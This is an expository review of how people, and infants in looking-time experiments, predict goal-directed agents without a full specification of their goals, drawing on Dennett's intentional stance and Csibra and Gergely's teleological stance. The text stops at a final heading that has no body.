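# Predicting purposive agents without a full specification of their goals

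## What it means to predict an agent by its purpose

People predict one another largely by asking what the other person is trying to achieve. When a friend gets up from the couch and walks towards the kitchen, anyone sitting with her expects her to go round the chair in her way, open a cupboard or the fridge, and come back in a few minutes with something in her hand. They can predict this without knowing exactly what she wants. She may want tea or a snack, and if she wants tea, they may not know which kind, how strong, or what she would settle for if the milk had run out.

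In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) use a shorter version of this scene to introduce their work on how people guess goals. Explaining or predicting something by the end it serves is called teleological reasoning, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end". It applies to hearts and corkscrews as well as to friends. Applying it to friends raises a puzzle, because the standard theory of goal-directed action assumes that someone has already specified the agent's goals in full.

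### Goals, utility functions and finite specifications

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines a goal as "a summary description of what an entity is attempting to achieve", and calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. In the paper's example, a driver sees a person walk straight up to a crosswalk and infers that the person means to cross. This is much quicker than using the person's leg movements to predict where they will be a few seconds later.

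Economists define goals more strictly. A preference ordering ranks outcomes, and a utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Suppose the friend puts tea at 3, a biscuit at 2 and staying put at 0, and the effort of going to the kitchen subtracts 1. Tea then comes to 2 and a biscuit to 1, so she makes tea. If the tea has run out, she takes the biscuit. If coffee is also at 3, it ties with tea, and the numbers don't determine which she makes. Korinek and Balwit say that fully specifying an agent's goals in a given environment also specifies her actions, except where there are ties. They add that goals can likewise be derived from actions, which is a much more contentious claim.

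A finite specification of a goal is a finite description, such as a formula or a program, that determines for every possible situation which outcomes would satisfy the agent and which she would prefer. Even a short rule can cover infinitely many cases. For example, "more money rather than less" ranks every pair of sums. But an agent can have a utility function that has no finite specification. If there are infinitely many outcomes, there are uncountably many ways to assign numbers to them but only countably many finite texts, so nearly all of these assignments have no finite description. An economist can therefore assume that the friend has a utility function without assuming that anyone, including the friend, could write it down.

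Korinek and Balwit treat an agent with fully specified goals as a simplification. They write that human goals are often amorphous, or easy to grasp but hard to express. People pursue several conflicting values, and their behaviour may not fit any utility function.

The computer scientist John McCarthy raised a different objection in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He objected to a "Socratic inquisition" that asks for precise concepts and takes precision to mean a test that works in arbitrary states of the world. He replied that belief and related concepts have meaning only within approximate theories. By that standard, "she wants tea" can be a good description of a friend in an ordinary kitchen, even if it leaves open what she would want if tea were poisonous or cost a month's pay.

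### Five ways for a goal to lack a specification

The claim that people predict an agent without a finite specification of her goal can mean five different things, which are easy to confuse.

The agent may have a definite goal that the observer doesn't know. The friend decided on peppermint tea before she stood up, but her host cannot tell whether she wants tea or a snack.

The observer may instead attribute only a coarse goal, such as "she wants something from the kitchen". A host can think this without having tea or snacks in mind, so it differs from weighing one against the other. Similarly, the driver at the crosswalk expects the pedestrian to cross without wondering where he is going.

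The list of possible goals may be endless. When a man leaves a hardware shop with a length of rope, a passer-by could keep thinking of things he might do with it indefinitely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the space of possible human goals "seemingly infinite". They point out that earlier computational models of goal inference started from a small, fixed set of candidate goals, and so don't explain how people come up with candidates.

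Sometimes a person has a goal but has not yet worked out what would satisfy it. The friend opens the fridge wanting something nice, with no idea yet what would count. Several philosophers regard this condition as normal in human deliberation. There is no exact goal yet for her host to know, and what she then says she wants may mislead him. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. He argues that language often forces people to declare a desire more specific than any they had, and that declaring it gives them an interest in getting exactly that. A precise answer to "what do you want?" is therefore weak evidence that the person had a precise desire before being asked.

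Finally, an end may be inexhaustible, so that no single achievement completes it. The friend comes back with two cups because she is a good friend, and being a good friend is never finished, however many cups she brings.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If observers hedge between tea and a snack, they are uncertain, but the friend may or may not have made up her mind. If they stop at "something from the kitchen", they haven't bothered to think in more detail, and she may still have an exact brand of biscuit in mind. An endless list can consist entirely of exact goals, such as fetching one biscuit, fetching two biscuits, and so on. Someone undecided between two puddings has an unsettled end but a list of only two goals. An inexhaustible end can have a very short specification. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a complete instruction for a thermostat, even though the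 thermostat can never finish carrying it out.

### Three stances, and the price of a prediction

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the predictor uses what the thing is made of, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. Physicists do this in the laboratory, and cooks do it when they predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the predictor ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The assumption fails for a clock full of liquid helium, and the predictor then has to use physics. The design stance is already teleological in the broad sense, since it relies on what the clock is for, but it does not treat the clock as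 choosing anything.

Predicting an agent by its purpose means taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett gives rules of thumb for working out the beliefs and desires. The predictor assumes that the agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. The predictor also assumes that the agent has basic desires, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain, and wants whatever it believes will help satisfy them.

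In the couch example, the friend has been in the flat before, so she knows where the kitchen is. She can see the chair, and it has been a while since lunch, so she will go round the chair and look for something to eat or drink. Predicting that she will go round the chair also requires what psychologists call the efficiency principle, the assumption that an agent pursues its goal by the available means that takes the least effort. The recipe requires a few wants that suit the occasion, not a utility function.

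A little information about an agent's purpose can be enough to predict the outcome, because a description in terms of the outcome leaves out the many ways of reaching it. Dennett imagines a contest between an ordinary human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both listen as a Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is apparently coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after computing, among many other things, the braking that prevents a collision at a crossing five miles away. The human can ignore the crossing because the driver will deal with it, and the route and traffic may vary enormously without changing the outcome.

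In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett notes that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli. These behaviours are all aimed at getting food, but he doubts that physiology would find a feature that they all share and other behaviour lacks.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, measures the saving in bits. Listing a picture of 900 black and white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, even with a list of stray dots added. For Dennett a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. An observer who can tolerate errors can shorten the description further by leaving out the stray dots. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot. Jones uses a crude pattern with a high error rate, while Brown uses an elaborate one that is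 right more often. Attributing a coarse goal to an agent is like using Jones's pattern. Both gamblers make money, and which of them does better depends on how long the calculations take and how much the errors cost.

Predicting an agent by its purpose can take far less work than predicting it from its mechanism. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to one simple rule about their neighbours, and somebody could in principle build a chess-playing computer inside it. Predicting the computer's next move from the rule would mean tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, while predicting it from the purpose only requires looking for the best chess move. The second prediction is more likely to be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break it.

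Predicting an agent by its purpose takes little effort, but the prediction is vague. Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. It cannot give a trader's exact orders, though it may support great confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today. Even a vague prediction must tell us something we didn't already know, as Dennett's example of a lectern shows. One could say that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and predict that it will stay where it is. The prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and chose the desire to fit. A coarse goal is therefore useful only if it rules out something that might otherwise have happened. "She wants something from the kitchen" does this, since it rules out her putting on a coat and leaving,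 but "she wants something" hardly does.

Philosophers also disagree about whether purposes really exist. In *On the nature of purpose*, Nora Ammann (2021) summarises an exchange of letters in which Alex Rosenberg argues that natural selection explains purposes away, while Dennett defends them as patterns that an observer with limited resources can use. This dispute matters little to the study of prediction. As Dennett notes, even Paul Churchland, a philosopher who denies that beliefs exist, agrees that we can predict people very well using everyday talk of beliefs and desires.

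### Heider and Simmel's film

People see purpose even in moving cardboard shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed undergraduate women an animated film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. They asked a first group of 34 to write down what happened. One gave an almost purely geometrical account, but even she ended by calling the large triangle "he" and having it break through the walls after "finding no opening". The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. All 33 said that the triangles fought, and that the large one tried to get out of the house and chased the small triangle and the disc.

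A second group of 36 viewers was told to treat the shapes as persons, so their use of human terms proves nothing. But they largely agreed on what each shape was trying to do from moment to moment, while disagreeing about the larger purpose behind it. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, and 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it. Their explanations of why the triangles fought varied much more. Half saw two men fighting over a woman. Eleven blamed the large triangle's character, and one of them described it as a witch trying to catch two children. Another viewer saw it as an angry mother whose children had come home late.

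Heider and Simmel stress that viewers inferred motives from the surrounding events as well as the movements themselves. A disc that enters a house may be hiding, or something may have pushed it in, and viewers decided which from what happened before and after. When a third group of 44 saw the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chases" to describe the scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

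Later work supports the basic finding. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews animations of only 13 to 23 seconds that tell stories going well beyond conflict. It also cites a three-year-old who, after watching a similar film, described a daddy who failed to catch the little one, got mad and broke the house. Some of these interpretations may need less reasoning about goals than they seem to. The review describes one computer model that contained no explicit goals and still predicted whether people would judge moving shapes to be interacting. But that is a more limited judgement than saying what a shape wants, and other experiments in the review suggest that the surrounding story matters as well.

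The film shows how readily people describe movement by its purpose. Viewers were not asked to predict anything, and since the shapes had no goals, no viewer could be right about one. It is also unclear what a viewer meant when she wrote that the triangle "tried to get out". She may have thought it had a definite aim whose details she had not seen, or there may have been no further details, either in her mind or in the triangle she imagined. Dennett describes a similar choice about real people whose behaviour does not clearly show what they want. A strong realist holds that they have particular desires that the intentional stance fails to detect, whereas Dennett holds that there is no fact about exactly which desires they have. The same choice arises when people predict the friend at the fridge by her purpose. They may assume she has a definite goal that they are merely unsure about, or they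 may reason with a purpose that is open-ended.

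## How infants predict an action from its end and its obstacles

Babies are a good test of how little an observer needs to know about a goal, because they can't ask people what they want and know very little about what people usually prefer. Yet from around six months they seem to expect people, and even moving shapes, to reach their goals by sensible routes. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argue that babies base this expectation on what the agent does, where it ends up, and what stands in its way.

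### The teleological stance

Gergely (2003) explained the proposal to roboticists in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*. An infant who watches a movement relates it to a later state and to the features of the surroundings that limit what the agent can do. The infant connects the three using the efficiency principle, which Gergely calls the principle of rational action. Gergely and Csibra call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance.

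Suppose a dog runs across a field in a wide arc and stops at a ball. If there is a pond in the middle of the field, the arc is an efficient way to reach the ball, so an observer who takes the teleological stance treats the ball as the dog's goal and the arc as its means. If the field is open grass, the arc is inefficient, and the observer has little reason to think the dog was after the ball, since it may just have happened to stop there.

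An observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the obstacles can work out the third. If she knows that the dog wants the ball and sees the pond, she can predict that the dog will curve around it. If the pond dries up, she can predict a straight run, even if she has never seen the dog run straight. If she sees the dog curve towards the ball through long grass, she can infer that the grass hides an obstacle. If she sees the dog curve around the pond but can't see the ball, she may be able to guess what the dog is running to.

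Some of these inferences are more exact than others. When the observer can see the goal and the obstacles, there is often a single best route, so the prediction is definite. When the observer sees someone detour through long grass, they can infer that something blocks the direct way, but it could be a pond, a ditch or a bull.

To compare routes, the observer also needs a rough idea of how much effort each would take. In a later book chapter, *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely admit that the true effort depends on facts about bodies and energy that infants don't know. They suggest that infants use rough substitutes, such as the length of a path, the number of steps in a sequence, and the fact that solid things can't pass through each other. The observer can therefore predict the action from one end state and a rough ranking of the ways to reach it, without knowing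 how badly the dog wants the ball, whether it would settle for a stick, or how wide a pond would make it give up.

### Why the infant need not think about minds

In Dennett's recipe for the intentional stance, the predictor starts by working out what the agent believes and wants. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that an infant can skip this step. They compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road: "to get to the other side" and "it wanted to be on the other side". The first refers to something that comes after the crossing, and it is a good answer if crossing is a sensible way to get there. The second refers to a desire the chicken had before it set off, which looks like a cause. But people judge both answers the same way. For the second, they ask whether crossing makes sense for a chicken that wants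 to be on the other side, not whether the desire was needed to set its legs in motion.

Csibra and Gergely conclude that explaining an action by a desire takes two steps. The observer first relates the action, the end state and the obstacles to one another, and then attributes to the agent a desire for the end state and beliefs about the obstacles. An infant can stop after the first step. If she sees a ball behind a wall, and the agent sees this too, adding "it believes there is a wall" won't change her prediction.

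Predicting an action from its end and its obstacles fails when the agent is wrong about the facts or is pretending. A man who searches an empty drawer for his keys isn't taking an efficient route to them, and his behaviour makes sense only if the observer supposes he thinks they are there. Csibra and Gergely propose that children learn to attribute beliefs and desires because this lets them keep treating such people as rational. They compare it to the invention of imaginary numbers, which made it possible to take the square root of any real number. Attributing mental states also lets a child change what someone does by informing, promising or pleading, rather than only by putting something in the way. Csibra and Gergely think even adults mostly predict actions without considering mental states unless they suspect the other person has the facts wrong.

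Showing that infants stop after the first step is much harder. Csibra and Gergely grant that their experiments cannot rule out that infants attribute desires. In 1998 they suggested a test with autistic children, who have particular trouble with tasks that require attributing mental states. If the teleological stance were just shorthand for such attributions, these children should also have trouble understanding simple goal-directed actions. Csibra and Gergely expected them to have none, but nobody had yet run the study. In their later chapter they accept evidence that seven-month-olds keep track of what others believe, but leave open whether infants under a year old use this when judging whether an action is efficient. Their claim is therefore best read as a claim about what the task requires. An observer can predict an agent's action from its end and its obstacles without attributing any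 mental states, even if infants do attribute them.

### The circle that jumps

Infants can't report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at events. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (Daum, Attig and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual looking-time test. The experimenter shows the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest (habituation), then shows two variations, only one of which fits what the infant should now expect. If infants look longer at one variation, the researcher concludes that they can tell the two apart, and usually that they found the one they looked at longer unexpected.

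Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method to test the efficiency principle. They showed 12-month-olds an animated film in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the rectangle. In one test film, the small circle made the same jump, now over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

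The infants had never seen the circle take the straight path, so if they were reacting only to novelty, they should have looked longer at that. Instead, they looked significantly longer at the old jump, and the straight path did not revive their interest at all.

For a control group, the experimenters put the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, but the circle still jumped. These infants then saw the same two test films and looked equally long at both. If infants simply found jumping more interesting than sliding, the control group should have looked longer at the jump too. Gergely's explanation is that the jump had never been an efficient way to reach the large circle, so these infants had not identified a goal and had no basis for an expectation. Equal looking fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because infants may look equally long at two films for many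 reasons.

Csibra and Gergely report that 9-month-olds also look longer at the pointless jump. The title of the 1995 paper attributes Dennett's intentional stance to infants, but in 1998 Csibra and Gergely used the same result to argue for a stance that involves no mental states. The new interpretation required no new data, which shows that looking times reveal little about the thinking behind them.

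In a 1999 study with three colleagues, Csibra and Gergely tested whether infants had seen a goal only because the circle looked alive, moving by itself as animals do. They removed such cues, so that infants had no evidence of how the shape had started to move and saw no animal-like movement. The infants still treated its behaviour as directed at a goal. Csibra and Gergely list experiments in which infants attributed goals to hands, puppets, robots, boxes and balls, and say that the only cue reliably linked to goal attribution is some variation in the agent's behaviour, as if it had a choice. In *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) review about 20 years of work, mostly on reaching, and conclude more cautiously that infants seem to attribute goals only to animate things and animated figures.

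Infants also seem to infer obstacles they can't see. In a 2003 experiment that Gergely describes, 12-month-olds watched the small circle jump while a screen hid the space below it. When the screen lifted, they looked longer if there was nothing there than if there was a barrier. The circle had jumped the same way in both cases, so the infants must have been reacting to whether the jump was justified.

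### Younger infants and impossible actions

At six and a half months, infants look longer when a person walks around the spot where a barrier used to be than when the person walks straight to the goal. Gredebäck and Melinder (2011), in *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, note that other researchers found the same with a robot and with a self-moving box. Infants of this age can't yet walk. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, use this kind of evidence against the view that babies understand only actions they have performed themselves. Infants understand the goal of an agent that jumps a barrier or climbs a hill months or years before they can do either.

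Infants even make a mistake that the efficiency principle would predict. In a 2008 study that Csibra and Gergely cite, infants expected a person to perform a biologically impossible action because it looked like the most efficient one. A baby might well expect this if it compares path lengths and has little idea of what an arm can do, but should not if it predicts people's movements from how bodies usually move.

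Experience also matters. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment in which researchers gave 3-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things well, Velcro mittens and toys that stuck to them. After some practice, these infants expected an adult in the same mittens to keep reaching for the same toy. Infants who hadn't practiced, or had only watched someone else use the mittens, didn't expect this. So infants may need practice before they can understand some actions, or may learn from it which actions are worth interpreting, even if they can later attribute goals to things that move very differently from them.

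Gredebäck and Melinder looked for the efficiency principle in even younger infants by measuring their pupils, which widen when a person pays closer attention or becomes aroused. Twelve infants with an average age of 134 days watched one person feed another a piece of banana with a spoon. In the odd version, the feeder put the banana on the back of the other person's hand, and she leaned forward and ate it. Sometimes a barrier blocked the way to her mouth, so that her hand was the only place the feeder could reach. At other times the barrier was placed where it blocked nothing.

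When the barrier blocked nothing, the pupils of 10 of the 12 infants widened as the banana landed on the hand. When it blocked the mouth, six infants' pupils did. The difference in average pupil size was significant (p = 0.03). With no barrier at all, however, infants reacted no more to banana on the hand than to banana in the mouth. This is hard for the efficiency account to explain, because putting food on somebody's hand is just as inefficient with no barrier as with an irrelevant one. Gredebäck and Melinder suggest that a barrier may help infants notice what limits the action, or that without it 4-month-olds accept the hand as a reasonable target. In their earlier work, 6-month-olds reacted in both situations. With so few infants and only one of the two expected effects, the case for the efficiency principle is much weaker at four months than at six.

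### Do infants simply expect the shortest path?

In most of these experiments, the efficient route was also the shortest one. Infants might therefore just expect things to take the shortest path to wherever they are going, an objection Gergely credits to the psychologist Paul Harris. This expectation would be a rule about geometry and wouldn't require any idea of effort or good reasons.

Csibra and Gergely reply that a path can only be the shortest path to somewhere, so infants who expect the shortest path already represent the movement as having an end. This is correct, but a movement can have an end point without having a goal. A dropped stone, for example, takes the shortest path to the ground, and nobody needs to think it is trying to get there.

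Their experimental reply is stronger. They showed 12-month-olds a rectangle that crawled like a worm towards a circle on the other side of a wall. It passed through a gap on the straight line between them, which was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through with visible effort. For one group, the gap was the only way through. For a control group, the upper part of the wall was missing, so the rectangle could have avoided squeezing by taking a longer way round, but it never did.

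Both groups then saw a wall with two gaps, a narrow one on the straight line and a wide one lower down. Infants who had seen the rectangle squeeze only when it had no alternative looked longer when it squeezed through the narrow gap than when it made the detour. They seem to have expected it to take the longer but easier way, which the shortest-path rule cannot explain. The control group looked longer at the detour. The difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.01), but Csibra and Gergely presented the study as a conference poster, and judging by its statistics, the sample was about 40 infants.

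Gergely offers two explanations for the control group. The infants may have learned that this particular rectangle likes to take the shortest path, or likes squeezing. Or they may have assumed that it had a good reason for squeezing that they hadn't noticed, and expected it to keep squeezing. If they learned a preference, they combine the efficiency principle with what they know about an individual, as adults do when they expect a friend to take the scenic route. The second explanation is more troublesome for the theory, because an observer who can always assume an unnoticed reason can count almost any behaviour as efficient, and so can predict very little from the principle.

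### Repeating the experiment over video calls

Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, compared their video-call version of the jumping test with the laboratory version that Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke had published in 2017. An agent jumped over a tall barrier whose height varied slightly between jumps, and it always adjusted its jump to match. Then a lower barrier replaced the tall one, and the agent jumped either as high as before or just high enough to clear the new barrier. A trial ended when the infant had looked away for two seconds, or after a minute of looking.

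| | Infants | Needlessly high jump | Efficient low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 20, aged 6 months | 16.25 seconds | 11.35 seconds |
| Video call | 27, aged 6 to 13 months | 19.68 seconds | 14.08 seconds |

Both differences in looking time were significant and of similar size, which is encouraging because home screens and cameras vary so much. But Liu took part in both studies, so the online version is not an independent check, and its infants were ten months old on average, so it doesn't confirm the effect at six months. Both comparisons also have a simpler explanation. Every earlier jump had matched its barrier, so an infant who had merely noticed the match would also look longer at the high jump, even without considering effort. The 1995 experiment is less open to this explanation because its infants had never seen what the circle did without a barrier.

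### Surprise is not prediction

An infant may look longer at a pointless jump because she expected a straight path, or she may have expected nothing in particular and noticed only afterwards that the jump made no sense. To find out whether infants predict an action, researchers have to track where they look before the action is complete.

Daum and colleagues took both measurements from the same 24 infants, aged nine months. An animated fish swam behind a disc in the middle of the screen and came out on the side of either a duck or a turtle. Each infant saw the fish go to the same animal eight times, and then the experimenters swapped the animals' positions. Amanda Woodward introduced this kind of swap in 1998, using a hand reaching for toys, to test whether infants connect an action with an object or a place.

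Looking times suggest that the infants connected the fish's movement with the animal it went to. Nineteen of the 24 looked longer when the fish went to the new animal in the old place than when it went to the old animal in the new place. But when the fish disappeared behind the disc on the first trial after the swap, only six looked ahead to the old animal. Nine looked ahead to the old place, and the other nine did not look ahead in time. Daum and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that looking time and anticipatory looking give different results. The contrast is real but should not be overstated, because the six-to-nine split among the infants who did predict is about what guessing would produce.

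A second experiment shows more clearly how predictions change with age. It used two test trials per person and a wider range of ages, with 24 people in each group. The figures are average percentages of trials. In the remaining trials, people did not look ahead.

| Age | Looked ahead to the old object | Looked ahead to the old place |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25 | 48 |
| 12 months | 27 | 42 |
| 2 years | 42 | 40 |
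| 3 years | 58 | 27 |
| Adults | 59 | 15 |

Even adults looked ahead to the old object in only 59% of trials, though presumably most of them could have said where the fish was going. So a child who doesn't look ahead may still have an expectation. Daum and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap in infants. Predicting has to happen quickly and with incomplete information, so babies may know the goal but be too slow to use it. Or babies may process what an object is separately from where it is, and only later learn to combine the two.

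An earlier study by Cannon and Woodward (2012) had reported that 11-month-olds who watched a hand grasp one of two objects did look ahead to that object, even after the objects swapped places. To find out why the two results differed, Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, changed the fish film step by step into the film of a hand, over five experiments with 144 infants aged 12 months. They removed the disc, replaced the fish and adjusted the timing. The original videos were not available, so they filmed the final version themselves, as close to Cannon and Woodward's as they could make it. A second laboratory tested 104 people: 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. Infants did not look ahead to the old object in its new place in any of the experiments. They followed the old path, whether the agent was a hand or a fish.

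Infants do look ahead in simpler scenes. According to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (2024), from about seven months they look at an object before a human hand reaches it, and some months later they do the same for a mechanical claw. But when the hand has only one place to go, looking ahead doesn't show whether the infant is predicting the goal or just continuing the line of movement. Ganglmayer and colleagues make this criticism of an influential 2006 study in which a hand put things into a container.

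These swap experiments bear on the efficiency principle only indirectly, because they test which of two things an infant takes to be the goal, and neither film contains an obstacle that would make one route better than the other. Two other results are more relevant. In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues adapted the 1995 barrier test to record infants' eye movements as well as looking times. The looking times showed that infants responded to whether the action suited its end and its obstacles, but the eye movements showed that 9-month-olds looked ahead to the path the agent had taken before. In Gredebäck and Melinder's earlier feeding study, as Daum and colleagues report, 6-month-olds' pupils reacted to the inefficient way of feeding, although the infants could not yet anticipate where the spoon would go. The evidence that infants can judge an action's efficiency after seeing it is therefore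 much better than the evidence that they can use efficiency to predict an action.

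## How much of a goal an observer needs to know

In the jumping experiments, the small circle reached the large one every time, so infants had seen the goal before the test began. Outside the laboratory, people often know less. A passer-by who sees a woman running along a station platform expects her to head for the train doors, even though he hasn't seen her catch the train and doesn't know why she is in a hurry or whether she would rather have taken a taxi. Several experiments have withheld this kind of information from infants to see whether they still form an expectation.

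### A chase that nobody sees finished

Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, showed infants an animated chase. A large ball follows a small one, which slips through a narrow gap between two barriers. The large ball goes around the barriers and keeps following, and both leave the scene before the large ball catches the small one.

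Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes two tests with separate groups of 12-month-olds. The infants had seen a small ball go through a gap and a large ball, too big to fit, follow it by a detour. For one group, the experimenters then widened the gap so that the large ball could fit through. These infants looked longer when it took its old detour than when it followed the small ball through the gap. For the other group, the experimenters revealed where the balls had gone. The small ball stopped there, and the infants looked longer when the large ball went past it and left than when it stopped beside it. Both differences were significant (p < 0.05). The infants seem to have worked out that the large ball was trying to reach the small one, although they had not seen it succeed before the tests.

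The same paper reports the experiment in which 12-month-olds inferred a barrier hidden behind a screen. Nine-month-olds failed both this task and the chase, even though infants that age already look longer at a needless jump. The ability to infer something unseen therefore seems to develop between 9 and 12 months. Southgate and Csibra later suggested that the younger infants may instead have failed the chase because they had too little experience of catching to think of it as a goal, or because the flat animation was hard to interpret. The flat animation can't explain both failures, because Csibra describes the hidden-barrier film as three-dimensional.

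A failed action seems to be harder to interpret than an unfinished one. In a 1995 study that Csibra discusses, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with an unfamiliar object. When the infants got the object, they did what the adult had been trying to do. Other researchers found that 12-month-olds could not do this. Csibra suggests that the younger infants may be able to work out the goal but have trouble ignoring the outcome they saw.

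Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, noticed two weaknesses in the chase experiment. The ending in which the large ball went past contained more movement, which might have held infants' attention. Also, since every infant had seen a chase, the experiment could not show that the chase made that ending surprising. Wagner and Carey gave both endings the same amount of movement and added a control group, who saw the large ball drop in from elsewhere and bounce round the barrier without chasing anything.

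After the chase, 20 infants looked at the passing ending for 14.59 seconds on average and the catching ending for 11.03, and 15 of them looked longer at the passing ending. In the control group, 12 of 23 infants did so, about what chance would produce. This fits the original interpretation, but the evidence is weak. The difference after the chase was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.035), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable. Wagner and Carey call the ability fragile.

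They also tried an unpublished variation in which the large ball followed the small one closely but never gained on it. Adults still called this chasing, but they meant following rather than trying to catch. Infants showed no preference for either ending. The infants may have seen no goal, or they may have seen following as the goal, in which case they had no reason to expect the large ball to stop beside the small one.

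### Seeing the action only once

In both chase studies, the test films played in a loop, so an infant could have learned the ending from the first showing or two and only then judged whether it made sense. Southgate and Csibra (2009), in *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, therefore showed the chase and its ending only once. They tested 32 infants, averaging 12.9 months old, in four groups of eight.

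The infants first saw a small red ball and a larger blue ball each move around the scene alone. Then the red ball entered with the blue one close behind. Half the infants saw barriers with gaps that only the red ball could fit through, so the blue ball had to keep going around them. The other half saw the same movements without any barriers, so the blue ball's detours had no purpose and often took it further from the red ball. After 20 seconds, the red ball stopped, and the blue ball came to rest either against it or somewhere else.

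With barriers, infants looked at the scene for an average of 14.9 seconds when the balls ended up apart and 8.4 seconds when they ended up together (p = 0.04). Without barriers, the averages were 10.1 and 12.6 seconds, which did not differ significantly. The distance between the balls changed the same way in both films, so the infants cannot have been reacting only to how one ball moved relative to the other. The barriers must have mattered, presumably because they made the detours a sensible way to chase.

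Looking time alone cannot show that the infants predicted the ending before they saw it. Southgate and Csibra reply that to judge the chase afterwards, a baby would have had to remember 20 seconds of detailed movements without interpreting them. This argument about memory is plausible, but it is not a measurement of prediction. The groups were also very small.

Southgate and Csibra mention that adults might describe the version without barriers as playing or teasing. Those are purposes, but a viewer can't use them to predict where the balls will end up. A viewer who thinks the blue ball is trying to catch the red one can expect them to end up together, even without knowing what the blue ball will do after that.

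### Must an observer know what the agent prefers?

Whether an observer expects an agent to keep pursuing a goal seems to depend on what else the agent might want. In 2005, Luo and Baillargeon showed infants of five and a half months a box that repeatedly approached the only object in a scene. They reported that once a second object appeared, the infants had no particular expectation about which one the box would approach. They proposed that the infants knew the box's goal but not which object it preferred, since it might have approached the first object only because there was nothing better.

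Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, object that if infants had to know how an agent ranks its options to predict its actions, knowing its goal would hardly ever help them. New things turn up all the time, and an observer rarely knows how an agent ranks them. An infant who saw one person chasing another would have to stop expecting the chase to continue as soon as the two ran into a crowd.

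Their explanation is that the infants never attributed a goal to the box. It moved straight to the only object present, without getting around an obstacle or passing up another object. If this explanation is right, giving infants another reason to attribute a goal to the agent should restore the expectation, even if they still know nothing about the agent's preferences.

Hernik and Southgate tested this with 48 nine-month-old infants. The infants watched four times as a red block entered from the top of the screen and moved to a single object. For one group, the block went around a wall in its way. A second group saw the same curved paths without the wall. The experimenters then moved the object to the other side of the screen and put a new one in its old place. The two routes were now mirror images, so neither object was easier to reach.

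The results from the first two groups did not settle whether infants had simply treated the wall as another object the block could have chosen. The experimenters therefore showed a third group a wall too short to justify such a wide detour.

| What the 16 infants in each group had seen | Looking time when the block went to the new object | Looking time when it went to the familiar object |
|---|---|---|
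| A detour that the wall made necessary | 10.76 seconds | 7.38 seconds |
| The same detour with no wall | 5.10 seconds | 5.99 seconds |
| The same detour round a short wall | 7.55 seconds | 9.72 seconds |

Only the first group showed a significant difference (p = 0.029), and 12 of its 16 infants looked longer when the block went to the new object. The case against the "another object" explanation depends on the comparison between the first and third groups, which only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

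The results show that 9-month-olds don't need evidence of an agent's preferences to form an expectation, but not that they leave preferences out altogether. An infant who expects the block to return to the familiar object is in effect expecting it to choose that object over the new one. Infants may assume that an agent will keep its goal when a new option appears, as a host might expect his friend to make her usual tea even though he has bought coffee. This assumption would let them predict what the agent will do without knowing how it ranks the options. However, Hernik and Southgate made both routes equally long, so the results don't show whether infants would still expect the block to return to the familiar object if the new one were much closer.

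### What a goal is for

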